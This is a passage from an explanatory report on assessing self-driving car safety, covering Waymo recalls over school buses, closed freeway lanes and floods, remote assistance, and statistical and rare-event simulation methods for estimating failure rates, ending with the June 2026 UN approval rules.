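Liu and Feng distinguish the rarity of dangerous events from the curse of dimensionality, the growth in combinations that makes a full grid of scenarios impossible. A road with few variables could still have only one dangerous event per 100 million miles. The two problems add to each other, and Liu and Feng think the combination is the root cause of what the industry calls the long-tail challenge.

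For a known danger, developers can select the informative clips or generate more of them in simulation. Liu and Feng warn that the network has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as from crashes. They also admit that the critical events are hard to define. If there were ten million kinds of danger that nobody had listed, a developer would not know which clips to select or generate.

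### Driving on past stopped school buses

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if the remedy is a software update to cars it owns. These reports give some idea of the unexpected situations a deployed fleet encounters.

In October 2025, after media reports, NHTSA opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars already had features to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, the system sometimes treated a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as being in the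 way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September and finished installing a fix on 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. A week later, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka's (2025) letter to Waymo on NHTSA's behalf, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents and wanted the cars off the road while children were being picked up and dropped off.

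Stopped school buses were clearly a listed situation, since buses stop for children every school day and Waymo had designed features for them. The fault came from a change to one part of the software that disrupted another, the sort of regression a fixed suite is meant to catch. Waymo doesn't explain in the report why its tests missed it. The test oracle, which decides whether a run passes, may have been too weak. For example, a scenario that ended as soon as the car had stopped would have counted as a pass.

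On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into the recall because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA has yet to establish what caused the later incidents, but in at least one of them a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer, which the software fix was not designed to prevent. The same visible failure, passing a stopped school bus, may therefore have several causes that engineers have to fix separately.

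### Driving into closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives the cause as "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

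By 29 June, all of Waymo's driverless cars had new software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow down in them. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the later filings, describes eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November into lanes closed with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Waymo then narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate, but three more entered coned-off lanes on 9 November. None of these 11 cases led to a collision.

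California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway service across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo filed a second recall over closed lanes on 19 November. It covered the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

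Construction zones are as ordinary as school buses, so this category was also listed. But crews close lanes in many ways, and a system can handle one arrangement of cones and signs but misread the next. The failures that continued after the June repair could have come from many rare variants within this familiar category, or from a planner that still gave too little weight to cones. Waymo's "and/or" wording allows either explanation or both, and the number of variants involved is unknown.

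The clusters also matter because every car in the fleet runs much the same driving policy, so a closure that confuses one car can confuse the next one that comes along. Seven entries on one day may therefore add only one surprise to the Good–Turing count, even if the regulator sees them as seven.

Koopman would count both recalls as edge cases. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. By his definition, any mistake a self-driving car makes without an equipment defect is also an edge case. This is a useful warning to companies that dismiss an incident as too rare to matter. But a definition that covers every such mistake can't show whether the mistakes have a few causes or millions, and the August school-bus fault looks more like a conflict between software features than a lack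 of data.

Neither recall shows that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers, because the reports list events without giving the number of miles driven or buses encountered. Waymo says its cars cause fewer injuries than comparable human drivers.

### Whether one repair can cover many kinds

The most optimistic reply to Koopman is that a driving system does not have to learn each kind of surprise separately. A car that has learned to avoid a ladder may also avoid a mattress. Suppose the ten million kinds fall into 100 families of 100,000, and one repair covers a whole family. Each family then has a probability of 10⁻⁶ per mile, which makes the hopeless case the same as the easy one. With 1,000 families, the car would meet each family an average of once in ten million miles, and the rate of surprises would fall by about 63% over that distance.

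Evidence for this kind of generalisation is mixed. In tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues, the strongest research planners handled unfamiliar objects better than situations that required unfamiliar behaviour. Waymo's construction-zone software evidently did not handle every later closure.

Some surprises involve only familiar things. Koopman gives the example of a person's hand on the pole of a stop sign. The car should stop and then go if the pole is fixed in the ground, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. In a case that led to another Waymo recall in November 2026, a car correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car set off and collided with another vehicle, according to Tiền Phong. The car had to remember an order from someone it could no longer see, so learning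 more about officers or crossing traffic would not necessarily have helped.

Koopman also doubts that retraining always works. He suspects that end-to-end systems make bad behaviour harder to remove, though he presents this as speculation.

### Noticing the unfamiliar and stopping safely

A car might not need to identify a surprise if it can detect that something is unfamiliar and respond cautiously. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every 10,000 miles, and a monitor catches 99% of them in time for the car to handle them safely. The rate of dangerous surprises then falls to one per million miles, without anyone having to list the kinds of surprise. But the monitor will also raise false alarms. If it raises one every 1,000 miles, there are about ten for every real surprise, and stopping on a freeway for no reason is dangerous.

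Koopman argued in 2018 that self-driving cars would need to detect surprises. He now says this problem is far from solved, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations it was not trained for.

A self-driving system must also respond correctly to what it detects. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, but still drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo, as an interim remedy, used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. Shrinking the operational design domain in this way is a sound response, but only to dangers the developer already knows about.

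Koopman's 2018 talk includes another option, a simple "checker" that steps in when the car leaves a region known to be safe. Like a runtime check, it doesn't need a list of possible objects, but it does rely on perception. A checker that only prevented collisions would also let the car pass a stopped school bus whenever the lane was clear.

### Asking a remote assistant

Robotaxi companies already rely on people for situations their cars do not understand. The car sends a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and answers. Koopman sets out four conditions for this to work:

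- The car has to know when to ask.
- The assistant has to understand the scene, sometimes including what happened before the question.
- The assistant needs enough time and enough control over the car to resolve the problem.
- The company has to keep the assistants' own mistakes rare, because the car usually cannot correct them.

In one of the Austin school-bus incidents, only the last of these failed. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and a remote assistant in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five ordinary passenger vehicles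 also passed the bus.

An assistant's wrong answer is easy to notice afterwards, but the car's failure to ask for help may be more common. Suppose the car asks for help in 90% of surprises and the assistant is right 99% of the time. About 11% of surprises still go wrong, 10% because the car never asked and about 1% because the assistant was wrong. Hiring better assistants would therefore barely reduce the total. Koopman also worries that hundreds of cars might need help at once during a power cut or an earthquake.

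The companies' dependence on remote assistance is good evidence that it is useful. Waymo expanded it as part of the construction-zone remedy. Measuring how much it lowers the failure rate would require knowing how often cars request help in unexpected situations and how often the answers they receive are right.

### Searching fleet data for failures

A developer can also try to find the kinds faster than the cars run into them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a Mobileye tool called Meteor that does this for the company's driving models:

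1. Meteor examines a failure and proposes a cause in words. For example, the model may miss pedestrians whose legs or head are hidden.
2. It searches millions of hours of recorded driving for similar scenes, and generates artificial ones if there are too few.
3. It tests the model on them. If the error comes back in many variations, Meteor accepts the explanation.
4. The developers train the model on those scenes.

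This partly solves the curse of rarity, because the training concentrates on informative examples. It also turns single failures into families, which the optimistic reply depends on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the tail is huge but "enumerable". They support this with examples, such as loose rubbish and an aeroplane on the road, but do not report how much Meteor reduced failures in traffic.

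The method can start only from a failure that somebody has recorded or generated. In the world with ten million kinds of surprise, a million hours of driving would contain about 3,000 surprises if they covered 30 million miles. That is 0.03% of the kinds. Whether that is enough again depends on how many kinds one explanation covers.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also argue that a low average failure rate is not enough. In their example, a car fails every time it meets a motorcyclist lying in the road. Such encounters are so rare that they hardly affect the average, but they consider the failure unacceptable because it is systematic. Their training method therefore targets the worst scenario, however unlikely it is. That is a reasonable aim for a developer, and a regulator might want to add it to a limit on the failure rate, but it can't replace that limit.

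### Measuring the tail

Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in the title of a 2018 slide, and whether rare driving events follow such a distribution is still an open question. The recalls don't settle it, because they involve situations that any driving instructor could have listed. Within a year, Waymo filed reports on school buses, floods, closed lanes and officers directing traffic. Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled its software because smoke might confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026). These recalls are better evidence that developers struggle with listed situations than that unlisted ones are endless.

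An operator could measure the tail from its logs by counting the kinds of surprise that first appear in each million miles. In the world with 100 kinds, the count would fall from 63 in the first million miles to less than one in the sixth. With ten million kinds, it would stay at about 100. If frequencies follow a ranking law, the operator could estimate a from how fast the count declines.

The operator would have to define in advance what counts as one kind of event, since lumping all lane closures together makes the tail of rare events look shorter. It would also have to start a new count for each new city or type of road, where the probabilities are different, and check that new software had not brought back old failures. Recall reports can't replace this count, because they omit the miles driven and most of the surprises the cars handled without trouble.

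## How much evidence a failure rate needs, and what rare-event simulation adds

A developer can estimate a failure rate by driving on real roads or by simulating traffic. Road driving includes every kind of event that occurs in traffic, whether or not anyone has listed it, but estimating the failure rate of a very safe system takes an enormous number of miles. Simulation is faster, especially if it concentrates on dangerous situations, but its estimate depends on a model of traffic.

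### Driving without a failure

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without failing is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−λn) when λ is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a developer needs so many failure-free miles that a system failing at rate λ would have had only a 5% chance of completing them:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

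American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so λ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate in their RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even a system whose true death rate is half the human one will probably fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance (e⁻¹·⁵) of driving 275 million miles without a death. After one death, the developer needs 435 million miles in total to make the same claim, and after two, 578 million.

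Kalra and Paddock also work out how far a fleet must drive to measure its rate within 20%, and to show that it is 20% better than human drivers:

| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
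| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All three rows use 95% confidence. The mileage in the second row is so large because precision depends on the number of events. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 events, and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. With the mileage in the last row, a fleet that is 20% better has an 80% chance of showing it. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50%. A fleet that is just 5% better would need 215 billion miles for the same 80% chance.

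Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because they are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and one study they cite suggests that about a quarter of injuries go unreported. The benchmark also covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, so a robotaxi company that operates only in certain cities needs a benchmark for those streets.

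### Which severities a fleet can settle

We can use the same arithmetic to work out what a large robotaxi fleet's record can establish. At the 2013 human rates, a fleet that has driven 200 million miles without a human driver would have had about 380 reported crashes, 154 reported injuries and 2.2 deaths.

If the fleet had half as many crashes, injuries and deaths as human drivers, the differences in crashes and injuries would be much too large to be explained by chance. But the fleet would have about one death where human drivers would have about two. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have at most one death in that distance 36% of the time, and none 11% of the time. So 200 million miles is enough to tell whether the fleet has substantially fewer crashes and injuries, but not whether it kills fewer people. A large fall in injuries makes a fall in deaths more plausible, but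 a system could avoid most low-speed collisions and still have a rare, deadly fault.

Real comparisons also depend on how companies and human drivers report crashes. Companies in the United States must report crashes of their automated vehicles, but not how many miles the vehicles drive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so nobody outside those companies can calculate how often their vehicles crash. Even for Waymo, the researchers had to make time-consuming adjustments because companies' crash reports differ from those for human drivers. Their result is good evidence about Waymo's crashes in general, but it doesn't cover other companies, and comparing deaths would need far more miles.

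### Evidence after a software update

The formulas assume that the failure rate stays constant, but a software update can change it. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, split evenly across ten software versions. If the developer counts only the current version's 27.5 million miles, the 95% limit is 3 / 27.5 million ≈ 1.09 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per mile, ten times the human rate.

To pool the miles, the developer must assume that the current version is at least as safe as the earlier ones were on average. This is often reasonable, since most updates fix faults, but a software release in August 2025 led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses. A single fault like that hardly changes the pooled record at first, because most of the pooled miles predate the update.

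Fast release cycles make this worse. A fleet that drives a million miles a week and changes its software every month collects a little over four million miles per version. If no injuries occur, that is about enough to pass the failure-free test for injuries, but it is far too little for deaths. Kalra and Paddock expect that statistically verifying a change in performance will take many millions of miles, and more as the vehicles improve.

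### Why plain simulation needs millions of runs

In simulation, a tester can run each new version through the same traffic without putting anyone at risk. The simplest way to estimate the failure probability p is to draw N situations from the base distribution, run them, and divide the number of failures by N.

The expected number of failures is Np, and chance makes the actual number vary by about √(Np). As a share of the expected number, the error ε is therefore about 1 / √(Np), which gives

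N ≈ 1 / (p ε²)

Estimating a failure rate of p = 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 10% of p takes ten million runs, of which about 100 fail. A 95% confidence interval of ±10% would take nearly four times as many runs.

The motorway results of O'Kelly and colleagues fit the formula. From 1.3 million plain runs, they estimated p = 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ for the rarest event they measured, which means it occurred about 16 times. The formula gives a relative error of 1 / √16 = 25%, and their standard error was 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is 25% of p.

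Events as rare as road deaths need far more runs. Each motorway run covers about 2 km, so one death per 92 million miles is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per run. Estimating that rate to within 10% would take about 7.4 billion runs. O'Kelly and colleagues simulate traffic up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. At that simulation speed, 1,000 processors would need about a year to finish the runs if the cars averaged 15 m/s. Runs that also produced camera images for the driving system were about 15 times slower.

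### Drawing dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous situations more common in the simulation than in traffic, then giving each failure less weight to compensate. If p₀(x) is the probability density of situation x under the base distribution, and p_θ(x) is its density under the new sampler, a failure in situation x counts as

w(x) = p₀(x) / p_θ(x)

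instead of 1. The estimate is the sum of these weights over all the failures, divided by the number of runs.

Suppose another car cuts in very close in one trip out of 1,000, and the ego vehicle crashes in 1% of those trips and in no others. The probability of a crash per trip is then p = 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵.

1. The tester makes close cut-ins happen in half of the runs instead of one in 1,000.
2. In 20,000 runs, there are about 10,000 close cut-ins and 100 crashes.
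3. Each crash gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002.
4. The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 20,000 = 10⁻⁵.

With 100 crashes, the error is about 10%, the same as for ten million plain runs. The tester needed only 1/500 as many runs because they knew in advance where the crashes were.

### Learning the sampler with the cross-entropy method

With real systems, the tester does not know where the crashes are. The perfect sampler would draw only failures, in the same proportions as in traffic. Every run would then have a weight of exactly p, so a single run would give the answer. But nobody can build this sampler without already knowing p. The cross-entropy method tries to approximate it in stages:

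1. Choose a family of samplers with adjustable settings θ, such as the average speed of the other cars, and start near the base distribution.
2. Draw a batch of situations from the current sampler and run them.
3. Pick out the most dangerous 1%, even if none of them is a failure yet.
4. Weight those runs by p₀(x) / p_θ(x), and adjust θ to make situations like them more common.
5. Repeat from step 2. The cutoff for the most dangerous 1% moves towards the failure threshold γ as the batches become more dangerous.
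6. Fix the best sampler, draw a fresh set of runs from it, and calculate the weighted estimate.

The weights in step 4 prevent the sampler from drifting towards situations that are dangerous but almost never happen. Step 6 uses new runs because the earlier ones were used to adjust the sampler.

Earlier studies had applied the cross-entropy method to simple lane changes and car following. O'Kelly and colleagues applied it to a whole self-driving system, including its perception, in traffic with six vehicles. Their sampler could vary all the starting values and driver settings, which they said gave a search space of about 500 dimensions.

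The sampler learned to box in the ego vehicle and made the cars behind it about 20% faster. Depending on the driving policy and the threshold, it produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The estimates for the policy that drove mainly by lidar, in events per million runs with standard errors, were:

| Threshold for the time to collision | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Plain, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
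|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

For the two rarest events, the cross-entropy method's standard error was about half to two thirds of that from the same number of plain runs. At 0.20 seconds it had no advantage, because plain runs already produced about 185 events. The cross-entropy estimate at 0.19 seconds is about 2.5 standard errors below the estimate from 1.3 million plain runs. A single gap of that size could be chance, or the sampler may under-sample some of the milder events because O'Kelly and colleagues trained it for the 0.14-second threshold.

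The 100,000 runs also exclude training, which took another 500,000 runs in 100 batches of 5,000. If the true value at 0.14 seconds is 12.4 per million, 600,000 plain runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million, roughly half that of the cross-entropy estimate. The cross-entropy method needs fewer runs than plain simulation only if the tester wants more precision. To reach a standard error of 10% at this threshold, it would need about 5.6 million runs including training, compared with 8.1 million plain runs. The reduction was modest in this experiment but should be larger for rarer events.

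### Weights in long, complicated runs

Small changes to the sampler can produce enormous differences in weight, because a run's weight is the product of one ratio for each quantity the sampler changed. Suppose another driver makes ten decisions a second for 30 seconds, and the sampler alters the probability of each decision by about 5%. If all 300 ratios are 1.05, the weight is 1.05³⁰⁰, or about 2.3 million. If all are 0.95, it is about 0.0000002. Most runs fall between these extremes, but a few heavily weighted runs can still account for most of the estimate.

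O'Kelly and colleagues kept the weights stable by limiting how far the sampler could move. For example, it could shift the average of each of the driver model's 404 settings by no more than 0.01. The limits also kept the simulated drivers reasonably human, but probably reduced how many dangerous events the sampler could produce. O'Kelly and colleagues left methods that work better with many dimensions to later work.

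Dense reinforcement learning, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the other drivers' behaviour only at critical moments. At all other times, those drivers follow the model of ordinary traffic, so their decisions have a ratio of 1. If only five of the 300 decisions change, the largest weight in the example is 1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28.

A neural network has to learn which moments are critical and which manoeuvre to make. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it would learn from rewards over whole runs, in which almost every moment is uneventful. Feng and colleagues address this curse of rarity by removing the uneventful moments from the training data and joining the critical ones together. They report that the trained traffic sped up safety evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, including in tests of a real car on a track with simulated vehicles around it.

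That is far more than the 2 to 20 times as many events in the motorway experiment, but the two studies tested different systems in different traffic. The speed-up also depends on how rare the event is, because plain sampling becomes less efficient as p falls.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Some methods break a very small probability into a product of larger ones. If one run in ten has a time to collision below 2 seconds, one in ten of those goes below 1 second, and the pattern continues for three more stages, the final event has a probability of 0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵. Each stage then requires estimating only a probability of 0.1. Multilevel splitting, the standard version, uses each threshold as a hard cutoff and discards the runs that don't reach it.

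Neural bridge sampling, which Sinha and colleagues developed, replaces the hard boundaries with a gradual penalty. At stage k, a run that is still safe gets the factor

exp(−β_k (f(x) − γ))

where f(x) − γ is its distance from the failure threshold and β_k (beta) sets how severe the penalty is. With β = 2, a run whose time to collision is 1 second above the threshold gets a factor of e⁻² ≈ 0.14. Failures keep a factor of 1. The method works as follows:

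1. Draw a set of situations from the base distribution and run them.
2. Raise β until the average factor falls to a chosen level, such as 0.1.
3. Copy situations in proportion to their factors, so that dangerous ones multiply.
4. Move each copy a little, using gradients that point towards greater danger and towards situations that are common in traffic.
5. Estimate how much probability the step from the old β to the new one removed. The "bridge" is a distribution halfway between the two stages, and a neural network reshapes both to make them overlap more.
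6. Repeat until a large share of the runs are failures, then multiply the estimates from all the stages by that share.

With a level of 0.1, this takes about five stages for p = 10⁻⁵ and about eight for p = 10⁻⁸. Sinha and colleagues show that the advantage over plain sampling grows roughly as 1 / (p (ln p)²), provided there are enough samples and step 4 explores each stage well.

They gave every method the same number of simulator calls, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the task. Taking the square root of their mean-square errors gives the typical relative error over ten trials:

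| Task | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a small car up a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Landing a rocket, first design | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Landing a rocket, second design | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Car racing, first policy | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Car racing, second policy | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

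Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error on every task. On the hill task, multilevel splitting did worse than plain sampling because it poorly explored the thin, curved region where the failures lay.

The racing policies also show why a tester would want a failure probability and not just an average score. Their average rewards were 903 and 899, with standard deviations of nearly 50, so an ordinary benchmark would have rated them equal, but the first policy was about 2.6 times as likely to perform disastrously.

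None of these tasks involves other traffic, and an error of 35% to 48% on the racing tasks is still large. Neural bridge sampling also requires gradients, which measure how the danger changes when the situation changes slightly. The racing simulator could not provide them, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a model to approximate them. A complete driving system with simulated cameras would probably need a similar model, and a poor approximation would make the search less efficient.

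### Failures that the sampler misses

A sampler adapted to one kind of failure can miss another. In the cut-in example, suppose the ego vehicle also hits stationary vehicles on bends in one trip out of 50,000, whether or not anyone cuts in. The true failure probability is then 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵.

Of the tester's 20,000 runs, about 10,000 have no close cut-in, and together these contain an average of 0.2 crashes on bends. About 82% of the time they contain none, and the estimate is 10⁻⁵, a third of the true value, with an apparent error of 10%. If one does occur, its weight is about 2 instead of 0.002, and the estimate jumps to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, nearly four times the true value. The estimates are correct on average, but a tester who does this once will probably get a figure that is too low and looks precise.

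If the 10,000 ordinary runs produce no crashes, the failure-free formula rules out only rates above 3 / 10,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 30 times the tester's estimate. Importance sampling therefore saves runs only to the extent that the tester has some other reason to believe the neglected situations are safe.

In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove that a sampler can underestimate a failure rate without any warning in the usual error figures. In a traffic version of their example, a neighbouring car's sideways drift follows a normal distribution, and the ego vehicle crashes if the drift reaches 4 standard deviations to the left or 3 to the right. The true crash probability is 0.00138. A sampler centred on the left-hand failures would reach the right-hand ones about once in 800 billion runs, so its estimate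 would settle on 0.000032, which is 44 times too low.

In one numerical test with two failure regions, a simple version of the cross-entropy method gave an estimate about 50% too low, while its calculated error stayed below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy sampler with two centres did well, but a tester would have to know how many centres to use.

The cross-entropy method may have missed a failure region in the second driving policy that O'Kelly and colleagues tested, which used camera images. With 50,000 runs each, the cross-entropy estimate was lower than the plain one at all four thresholds. At 0.24 seconds, it was 190 ± 31 events per million runs, compared with 432 ± 90. O'Kelly and colleagues consider the cross-entropy estimates better calibrated, but they report no larger plain sample for this policy to check them against. The plain estimates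 are noisy and may have come out high by chance. But the smaller standard errors of the cross-entropy estimates are not evidence against a missed failure region, because missing one also makes the errors look smaller.

### Samplers with a guaranteed upper bound

For certification, a rate that is somewhat too high is safer than one that is too low. Arief, Bai and colleagues therefore estimate an upper bound instead of the failure probability itself:

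1. Run a first set of situations, chosen by any method that finds some failures, and label each one safe or failed.
2. Assume that making a safe situation milder in every respect never makes it fail. Each safe run then clears all the milder situations as well.
3. Treat everything that no safe run has cleared as a failure.
4. Train a neural network to draw a simpler boundary that still contains all of those possible failures.
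5. Find the most likely point in each part of the enlarged failure region, and build a sampler with a centre at every one.
6. Estimate the probability of the enlarged region by importance sampling.

The enlarged region contains every real failure, so its probability is at least p. Some sampling error remains in step 6, but it can be controlled because the region's boundary is known.

The researchers tested this method on a car that follows another for 60 seconds while the leader changes its throttle at random every 4 seconds. By their calculation, the method needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. The car behind used a simple formula to choose its acceleration, with no cameras or learned policy.

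The upper bound can be much higher than the true rate. In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) tested a car with one vehicle cutting in ahead and another following closely behind. The crash probability was about 2 × 10⁻⁵, but the bound was 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. A developer who had to show a rate below 10⁻⁴ would have narrowly failed, even though the system was five times better than required. Repeating the first stage in several rounds reduced the bound to about 2.5 times the true rate. For a network that reads traffic signs from noisy images, a problem with many more dimensions, the bounds were 14 and 9.5 times too high.

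Arief, Cen and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the rate directly but gives up the guarantee. Its estimates were within 2% of the reference value in both tests. Not counting the work of building the sampler, it needed 43 times fewer runs than plain sampling for the traffic signs, but only 2.4 times fewer for the car. For the traffic signs, finding the first 100 centres took 72 hours, and they stopped there although many more remained.

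The guarantee depends on step 2, which is close to the assumption that Li and colleagues call rationality. The planner with two braking profiles violates this assumption. Because it runs safely at a gap of 30 m, every larger gap would be counted as safe, including those where it crashes, and the "upper bound" would leave out those crashes. Five of the eight autopilots that Li and colleagues tested were irregular in this way. In the car-following example, Arief, Bai and colleagues checked the assumption by plotting pairs of the first five of the leader's 15 actions, which supports it but doesn't prove it.

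A simpler safeguard, which needs no such assumption, is to draw 10% of the runs from the base distribution and the rest from the learned sampler, and to calculate the weights for the mixture. No weight can then exceed 10, which limits how much a single unexpected failure can distort the estimate. The runs from the base distribution also give a weak but independent upper limit on the rate of failures that the learned sampler misses.

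### The answer is only as good as the traffic model

All these methods estimate the failure probability in the simulated traffic. If the simulation assumes close cut-ins happen in one trip in 1,000 but they actually happen in one in 500, the real cut-in crash rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the estimated 10⁻⁵. More runs would bring the estimate closer to 10⁻⁵, and its standard error would not include the mistake in the base distribution.

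Sinha and colleagues assume that the base distribution is known, and warn that a gap between it and reality could lead to overconfidence. Even a small gap mattered in their hill-driving task, which used a controller that other researchers had formally verified for a range of starting positions with the car at rest. When Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, the controller failed to reach its verified performance in about 16 of every million runs.

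In the motorway experiment, O'Kelly and colleagues learned the other drivers' behaviour from recordings but chose the distributions for the starting conditions themselves. Every vehicle starts at between 10 and 20 m/s, so a stationary car or one doing 40 m/s has no chance of appearing at the start. Kinds of event outside the model, such as a ladder on the road, have zero probability in the simulation, however dangerous they are. The recordings also show how people drive around other human drivers, and they may drive differently around a self-driving car.

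A tester can check how much the estimate depends on doubtful assumptions. In the cut-in example, doubling the assumed frequency of close cut-ins raises each crash's weight from 0.002 to 0.004, which doubles the estimate without any new runs. The tester can repeat this for many plausible traffic models and report the highest estimate. This works only for situations the sampler has drawn. Better models also help, such as Chen and colleagues' heavy-tailed model of braking.

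After a software update, the tester can run the new version on scenarios drawn from the same base distribution, which takes much less time than collecting new road miles. But a sampler trained to find the old version's failures may miss a fault that the update introduced. Training a new sampler, or at least adding new runs drawn directly from the base distribution, is safer but gives up some of the time saved.

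Engineers can also check the simulation against road miles. If the simulation predicts 20 hard stops per 1,000 miles and the fleet records 60, either the traffic model or the simulator is wrong, and days of fleet driving can be enough to reveal the error. Reported crashes allow a similar check after tens of millions of miles. Agreement on these more common events makes the simulation more credible, but deaths may come from quite different situations, such as very high speeds or a pedestrian lying in the road, for which the fleet has little data.

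## What approval rules and safety cases ask for besides scenario tests

Authorities have to decide whether to approve a self-driving vehicle long before its current software has driven enough miles to establish its failure rate. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules for that decision. They centre on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Scenario tests supply part of the evidence.

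### The UN rules of June 2026

The forum, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted two texts with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The other text, a Global Technical Regulation, is a model for national law. According to the session record in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), twelve parties voted for it, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

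UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. In a treaty notice of 30 July, however, the United Nations (2026) said that Regulation No. 185 will not bind countries that object or decline to apply it.

The manufacturer has five main duties:

- It must run a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the system's life, and an auditor checks them.
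- It must test the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads.
- It must show that its test methods are credible. For simulators, UNECE lists an amendment under which the manufacturer documents what each set of simulation tools is for and where its limits lie.
- It must submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- It must monitor the vehicles after approval and report what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* calls "critical and significant occurrences". Each vehicle also carries a data recorder.

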